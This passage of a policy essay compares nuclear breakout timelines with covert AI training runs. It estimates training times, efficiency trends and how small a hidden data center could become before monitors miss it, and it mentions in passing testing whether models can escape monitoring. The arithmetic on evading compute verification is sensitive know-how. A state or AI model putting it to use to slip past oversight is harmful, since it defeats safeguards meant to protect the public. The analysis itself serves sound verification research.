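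Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calls the one-month goal puzzling because the IAEA itself estimates that a state could turn the metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. He thinks that estimate is realistic, since Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he also thinks a month is too short for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff would barely have time to write a report, let alone wait for the agency's board and the Security Council to act on it.

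Detection within a month can therefore come too late to prevent a first bomb if the state has prepared everything else. It may still come before a second bomb, and the prospect of detection may discourage a state from trying.

### How long a training run takes

Four numbers determine the length of a training run:

Time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

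A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes between two and three times the computing that went into the largest Llama 3.1 model. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If a developer has 10,000 H100s and achieves 40 percent of that speed, the chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and finish the run in 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes 29 days.

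| Size of run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

The shortest times are theoretical, because a small run cannot keep a million chips busy. Larger runs can also be slower than the formula suggests. *Apertus* (2025) describes a language model trained at a Swiss supercomputing center with about 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The developers estimate that 4,096 chips would realistically need about 90 days for such a run, including overheads. The formula gives 48 days, assuming each chip averages 40 percent of 10^15 FLOP per second. Over 90 days, the average would be only about 21 percent. A hidden project might do no better, particularly if it had to split its chips between sites.

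An AI agreement that followed the IAEA's logic would set a detection goal shorter than the training run it was meant to prevent. Monthly visits would be enough to interrupt a 290-day run but might miss a 29-day one. A stricter limit on training makes detection harder, because a run that violates it can be smaller and finish sooner. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A data center with 100,000 H100s could in theory exceed that limit in seven hours, so only continuous monitoring could catch such a run before it finished.

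The 16 H100s that the treaty would leave unmonitored would need about five years to reach the same limit. Outsiders would have plenty of time to detect the training run, but such a small cluster would show very few signs of it.

### The run and the rest of the project

When an AI project starts from nothing, the training run is the last step. The developer first has to buy chips, prepare a site, hire staff and run experiments, and each of these can attract attention.

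The fastest frontier data center took around four months to build, and the fastest planned site of a gigawatt or more should take 12 months, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Most large sites take 18 to 30 months from planning to operation. A government that had to avoid public permits and well-known contractors would probably build more slowly than the fastest of these.

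The timeline below compares four projects. Both AI projects use 100,000 H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The chips for the new data center arrive by the time the building is ready. The new enrichment plant follows the pace of Fordow, where after three years Iran had built underground halls but had not installed any centrifuges.

| Time since the decision | New hidden enrichment plant | New hidden data center | Existing centrifuges and 60% uranium | Existing data center |
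|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Planning | Planning | Enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb | A quarter of the run complete |
| 1 month | Planning | Construction | Metalwork and other bomb parts | Run complete |
| 5 months | Construction | Run complete, at record building speed | Other bomb parts | Model in use |
| 1 year | Construction | Gigawatt site ready, at the fastest planned speed | First bomb, by the American estimate | Model in use |
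| 19 to 31 months | Construction | Run complete, at ordinary building speed | More bombs | Model in use |
| 3 years or more | Enrichment starts; material for a bomb about 3 months later | Model in use | More bombs | Model in use |

A state with spent reactor fuel might need much less time than the first column shows. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study that found a small, crude reprocessing plant could be running four to six months after construction began, and could produce 10 kilograms of plutonium metal, more than one significant quantity, about a week later.

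A longer project gives outsiders more time to find it. Iran Watch assumes that every day of covert work carries some risk of exposure, for example through an insider who talks or a careless mistake. If outsiders found covert AI projects as quickly as past nuclear programs, half of which were discovered within nine years, they would have about an 8 percent chance of finding a 13-month project before it finished, but only a 0.6 percent chance of finding a one-month run. The true chance should be higher for a project that builds a new site for 100,000 chips, because such a site is much easier to see than a centrifuge plant, but this doesn't apply to a run inside an existing data center.

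### Starting with what a state already has

Nuclear breakout estimates assume that the state already has centrifuges and uranium, which it obtained for a permitted purpose, or at least openly. The equivalent in AI is a company or government that already has a large data center and uses its chips for a forbidden training run. Comparing a week of enrichment with the years it takes to plan and build a data center can therefore be misleading.

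In that case, the AI project takes a month to produce a model. That is longer than Iran needed in 2025 to enrich the uranium for a bomb (less than a week), but shorter than the time needed to build the whole weapon (perhaps a year).

The two cases differ more in who would notice, because no international inspectors work in AI data centers. The Congressional Research Service writes that the IAEA would almost certainly detect an attempt to make bomb material at Iran's known plants, which is why American officials long thought Iran would use secret ones. That judgment dates from when inspectors had regular access.

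A partly trained model can shorten an AI breakout, just as uranium enriched to 60 percent shortens a nuclear one. If an agreement allowed runs of up to 10^26 FLOP, a developer could openly train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Continuing the training to a forbidden 1.1 × 10^26 would take 100,000 H100s about six days. Inspectors would therefore need to know which models a state had saved as well as how many chips it had.

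Finke's proposal shows why the starting point matters. He recommends that states give four months' notice before they withdraw from an agreement limiting AI. He chose that period with a rival in mind that is outside the agreement, has acquired enough chips, and is starting to build a site for them. A rival that already had 100,000 H100s in a working data center could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a quarter of that time.

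A similar worry applies to agreements that let the number of chips keep growing. The follow-up post to *Plan A* describes an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who compares the extra chips to "dry tinder". The rules would bar their use in the most dangerous research, but if the agreement collapsed, their owners could quickly redirect them to it. The post suggests a version of the plan that would mainly limit computing power instead of research methods. That would be closer to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which lengthened breakout time by limiting centrifuges and uranium.

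### A window that shrinks during a pause

Growth in computing power can also shorten the time available to respond to later cheating, even while both sides obey the rules. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the rival secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7.

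To keep its lead, the leader has to detect the cheating and restart its own program within that time. In Gan's example, ten months would be soon enough to detect a violation that began at the start of the pause, but too late for one that began a year into it. A promise of detection "within a year" would therefore offer less protection the longer the agreement lasted.

Gan also calculates how likely detection must be to deter cheating. With the payoffs he assumes, a 32 percent chance of discovery within the window is enough, because a state that is caught loses the benefits of cooperation. But at that level of detection, a state that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of success. By his formula, to lower that to 10 percent, monitors would need to find a violation within about five months on average at the start of the pause, and within two and a half months two years into it.

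These figures are inputs and results of a scenario, not forecasts. The argument also assumes that overtaking the leader temporarily gives the rival a decisive advantage. In Gan's baseline, a rival that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only that level matters, the rival's temporary lead would not win the race.

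### What discovery can still undo

Once a covert nuclear program is discovered, other governments can try to remove its nuclear material or destroy the plants that make it, but both options are less reliable than they sound. Iran's enriched uranium is still in the country after the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026, according to Grossi. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. Iranian officials have rejected proposals to send it abroad, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

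Bombing also leaves equipment and knowledge behind. Just before the June 2025 strikes, nearly 4,000 of Iran's advanced centrifuges were installed but not running. This made them less vulnerable, and Iran Watch thinks some may be salvageable. It also thinks any new enrichment is now more likely to be secret. Even before the strikes, State Department officials thought that returning to the 2015 agreement's limits would no longer restore a full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges.

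Still, a given quantity of uranium can be in only one place. If Iran handed over its stockpile, inspectors could weigh it and compare the result with their earlier measurements, and Iran would no longer have the uranium they took away.

An AI project has a comparable target only during the training run, when other governments could cut the site's power, seize its chips or bomb it. This might only delay the project, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and could resume from the latest one on other chips.

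Once the run is over, the owner can copy the result. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. About 30 H100s have enough memory to run it, so a state that lost its main data center could keep running it on a cluster the size of a shipping container. If the owner agreed to delete the model, inspectors could not confirm that every copy was gone, and someone else may have stolen one. The AI Futures Project lists whether such theft can be reliably prevented as an unsolved problem.

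Attacks on chips would still have some effect. Thirty H100s can run a model for a small group of users, but not the thousands of copies that might automate a country's research or attack many networks at once. Unlike bomb material, a hidden model also becomes outdated as rivals build better ones.

The deadline for detection therefore depends on what other governments want to do. If they want to stop the model from being built, they have to act before training ends, which may be less than a month after it starts. If they only need to repair their networks, limit the model's access to chips or catch up with it, they have until its owner has used it to gain an advantage they cannot reverse.

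## Whether rising efficiency will make AI projects too small to find

All of these training times are for runs of a fixed size. But the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling as developers find better methods, and new chips do more computing with the same electricity. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). If the cost of training leading AI systems falls similarly, a project that needs a conspicuous data center today could fit into an ordinary building within a few years.

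### How fast the requirement is falling

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Analysts usually express its growth as the yearly fall in the FLOP needed to match an earlier result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fall at about sixfold.

No single test can compare weak models with strong ones, because a hard test gives all weak models a score near zero and an easy one gives all strong models full marks. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training FLOP, F, as follows:

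C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more computing, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Estimating k requires groups of models that differ in size but not in method. Three such groups had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year's gain reduces the computing a developer needs to reach the same capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

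The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold fall each year, the Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold fall, and the full range is 1 (no fall) to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold. They also lacked the data to test whether efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, so they assumed that it does.

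Scher and Thiergart use a lower estimate of threefold a year, from an earlier study led by Ho that covered 2012 to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly the computing needed to match a level someone else has already reached falls. Its data for 2023 to 2025 suggest a 16-fold or 60-fold fall each year, depending on how MIRI averages the results. For the following year, MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

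A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objects that these results come mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computing. Almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. Still, a covert project copying a known capability would itself be catching up, so MIRI is measuring the more relevant kind of progress, even if its figure is too high.

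### From 100 megawatts to one

The energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers also rose about 1.34-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, mainly because of newer chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Gains in hardware and algorithms multiply, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out, so this gain and the sixfold yearly gain from algorithms together come to about eightfold a year. At that rate, for a run of the same length, a capability that needs a 100 MW site this year would need about 12 MW next year and about 1.5 MW the year after, which is below the roughly 10 MW at which public satellite methods become unreliable.

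| Yearly improvement | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (algorithms 6, chips 1.34) | 100 MW | 12 MW | 1.5 MW | 0.2 MW |
| 4-fold (algorithms 3, chips 1.34) | 100 MW | 25 MW | 6.2 MW | 1.5 MW |
| 6-fold (algorithms only) | 100 MW | 17 MW | 2.8 MW | 0.5 MW |
| 3-fold (algorithms only) | 100 MW | 33 MW | 11 MW | 3.7 MW |

The last two rows describe a project that has only the chips it hid before an agreement began, so it gains nothing from newer ones. The rate for chips is fairly well measured, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 1.43, so most of the uncertainty comes from algorithms.

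Better chips make a site smaller and cooler, but they don't help a state hide computing power from an inventory that counts in H100-equivalents. Better algorithms help with both because they reduce the computing power a project needs. A 1 MW site with 1,000 H100s, for example, would hold 0.005 percent of the world's AI computing power as of mid-2026, too little for any realistic inventory to show that the chips were missing.

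The calculation assumes that the hidden project knows the best methods and that the trends will continue and apply to small runs as well as large ones. It also covers only the final training run, but a developer needs more chips for experiments beforehand and perhaps for using the model afterward.

A state willing to wait could use even less hardware. Suppose developing a capability today takes one month on 100,000 H100s, and a state has 1,000 H100s hidden. If it started now with today's methods, it would need 100 months. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, the state would finish soonest by waiting about 18 months and then training for about 7, for a total of 25 months. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it would wait two years and train for 11 months, for a total of 35. During the wait, it could keep the chips in storage, where they would use no power and give off no heat.

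### Leading models under 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic later clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

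A 10 MW site with 10,000 H100s could complete such a run in about 290 days, and a site that size is on the edge of what public satellite methods can find. So a state that knew Anthropic's methods could in principle have trained one of these models at a single such site, without splitting the run between sites as Scher and Thiergart's example of 20 hidden clusters requires.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates, replied to backslashN that he now guessed one family of Claude models had taken half as much computing as he previously thought. Analysts misjudged the computing used to train these models even though Anthropic had not hidden them and outsiders could use them. Monitors who similarly overestimate the computing needed will watch only sites larger than a covert project requires. A 2023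 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, a threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not have crossed.

The figure is an imperfect guide to what a covert project would need. Kaplan wrote "most", and Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models probably took more. He guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0, and thinks newer methods might cut that to 10^26. Some of the models under the line may also have learned from the outputs of a larger model (distillation). Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their estimates because counting only the final run can miss much of the computing behind them. A covert project that used distillation would have to train the larger model first or get access to someone else's.

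Kaplan's figures also suggest that training compute is becoming a poorer guide to capability. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies set shared limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic would rather base limits on tests of finished models, including tests of how well they can escape monitoring, and on the work of outside evaluators with access to the companies. Governments searching for an undeclared site could use neither method and would have to judge the project by the size of its site, which is becoming a less reliable measure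 of what the project can achieve.

### Why a hidden project might still fall behind

Open projects benefit from better methods too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an "access effect", which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", which lets everyone get more from the computing they have. Developers with the most computing therefore tend to stay ahead and usually reach new capabilities first.

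Faster algorithmic progress shortens the time between open projects gaining a capability and hidden ones matching it. If both sides know the same methods and neither adds chips, a hidden project with a fraction s of the leader's computing power lags by ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g) years, where g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. With 1 percent of the leader's computing power, it would be 4.2 years behind at a threefold yearly gain, 2.6 years at a sixfold gain, and 1.5 years at MIRI's 20-fold rate.

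A hidden project may also struggle to improve its own methods. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that they help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, one method saves a tenth of the computing in a run of 10^20 FLOP but three-quarters in a run of 10^25. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, is a real example. Its advantage over earlier designs grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A project with few chips would benefit less from such methods, and its small experiments might not show that they were worth having. If many improvements are like this, the computing needed for small runs is falling more slowly than the table suggests.

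It is unclear how much a shortage of chips would slow the research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With a tenth of the compute and the same number of researchers, progress would be 2.8 times slower. If AI systems did the research on the same chips, labor would also fall to a tenth, and progress would be 10 times slower. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 6 times lies between the two, but its follow-up post to *Plan A* lists as an open question how much a limit on large experiments would slow progress. Half of the past innovations Barnett counted needed no more than eight H100s, which suggests that such a limit might not stop much.

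An agreement could also slow the rise in efficiency. Developers achieved the recent gains while adding chips very quickly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computing drives progress in algorithms. If that model is right, a halt to new chips would eventually slow the fall in the amount of computing that both open and hidden projects need.

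Finally, the best methods may stay secret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Such secrecy would hold back a country with no leading AI company of its own. It would do much less to hold back the United States or China, whose governments could turn to their own companies, or a state with spies inside a foreign AI company.

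Some agreements would even make these methods public. Under *Plan A*, developers would have to share their research openly, partly so that each side could see what the other was doing. In the comments on the follow-up post, its author accepts that "algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't", and says the plan adds computing to the open projects for this reason. The AI Futures Project also wants to encourage scale-dependent methods, which would help only projects large enough to be legal and visible. The commenter backslashN takes Kaplan's figures to mean that unmonitored computing may soon be dangerous, if it isn't already. Another commenter concludes that a pause could not last as long as the plan assumes.

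### Keeping pace and reaching a dangerous level

Whether these replies are reassuring depends on why a covert project matters. By a relative standard, it matters if it can match or overtake visible projects. By an absolute standard, it matters once its model can do something sufficiently dangerous, whatever other models can do by then. Pilz and colleagues mention exploiting software flaws, designing biological weapons and evading human control as examples of dangerous capabilities.

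Being 2.6 years behind its rivals probably defeats the purpose for a state that wants a decisive lead over them. But if a state wants help with a biological weapon, and the leading models could provide that three years ago, the delay no longer protects anyone. New methods are hard to find with few chips, but a hidden project can wait for open projects to find them. Secrecy and scale-dependent methods could delay a small project, perhaps by years, but it can still reach a dangerous level without keeping up with other projects.

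A pause weakens the replies even when a hidden project is judged against the leading developers. If those developers stop improving their models, a hidden project with 1 percent of their computing power can catch up through efficiency gains alone. That would take about 2.6 years if efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, and longer if the pause slowed research everywhere.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use their head start to find and fix software flaws with their stronger models before weaker models can exploit them. A hidden model would then have to be more capable to be dangerous. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage even over defenders with better models.

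Monitors would also have to change what they look for. Tracking chips should stay useful for longer than searching for hidden sites, but not indefinitely. Once less advanced chips are good enough, a state might build a secret factory to make them, though Koopmanschap and Barten think such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centers it supplied. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state could pool large numbers of gaming processors, which no proposed count of AI chips would include. They think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice this if done on a large scale.

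### When enrichment plants shrank

Nuclear inspectors have already dealt with a technology, uranium enrichment, that became much easier to hide. The Manhattan Project's gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, K-25, was half a mile long. Diffusion takes roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours for each separative work unit, while modern centrifuges take about 50. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb a year would use an average of 1.1 MW by diffusion but about 0.02 MW with centrifuges. Real diffusion plants used far more than 1.1 MW because they pumped the gas through thousands of stages and were impractical at a small scale.

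This roughly fiftyfold fall took about thirty years, from K-25 in 1945 to the first commercial centrifuge plants in the 1970s. If an AI project's power needs fell eightfold each year, they would drop by the same factor in 22 months. Centrifuges have since improved more slowly. Iran's more advanced machines do five to six times as much work as its oldest. A uranium bomb still needs about as much highly enriched uranium as before, however small the plant. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for the computing a dangerous AI model requires.

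Governments could not find small centrifuge halls the way they had found diffusion plants such as Lanzhou, so they relied more on insiders and suppliers. This worked better against Libya than against North Korea. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* describes a pattern in which detection improves in bursts after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's program led to the Additional Protocol six years later, and the exposure of the Khan network led analysts to combine data on trade, shipping and business contacts. Even if the computing needed for a given AI capability fell threefold a year, it would fall more than 700-fold in six years.

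### Hiding tools against detection tools

David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who wrote that article, turn this pattern into a simple model of nuclear proliferation. They define a Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is a state's ability to build a bomb undetected, which improves with tools such as 3D printing and AI. D is the ability of other governments and inspectors to detect the work. P is initially set at 20 and D at 50, so the index, P minus D, starts at −30, in the detectors' favor. When it rises above zero, a state is more likely than not to build a bomb undetected.

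The important assumptions are about how P and D grow. P follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then leveling off, because companies develop most of the tools for ordinary customers. D rises in steps, because governments and international agencies usually act only after a failure. The units are abstract, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organize the argument, not as a forecast. They conclude that detection may no longer be enough unless governments also control the tools that help proliferators.

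Another example with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on these assumptions. Suppose P follows an S-shaped curve toward a maximum of 100, at a growth rate of 0.5 a year. If D stays at 50, P overtakes it after 2.8 years. If a crisis raises D to 70 before then, P overtakes it after 4.5 years. But if P can never rise above 60, raising D to 70 means P never overtakes it.

There is some reason to expect a limit on how much rising efficiency can help a state hide a nuclear program, since no tool removes the need for fissile material. AI development has a similar limit only if a dangerous model will always require more chips than a state can hide. The number of chips required has kept falling so far, and the evidence does not show where it will stop.
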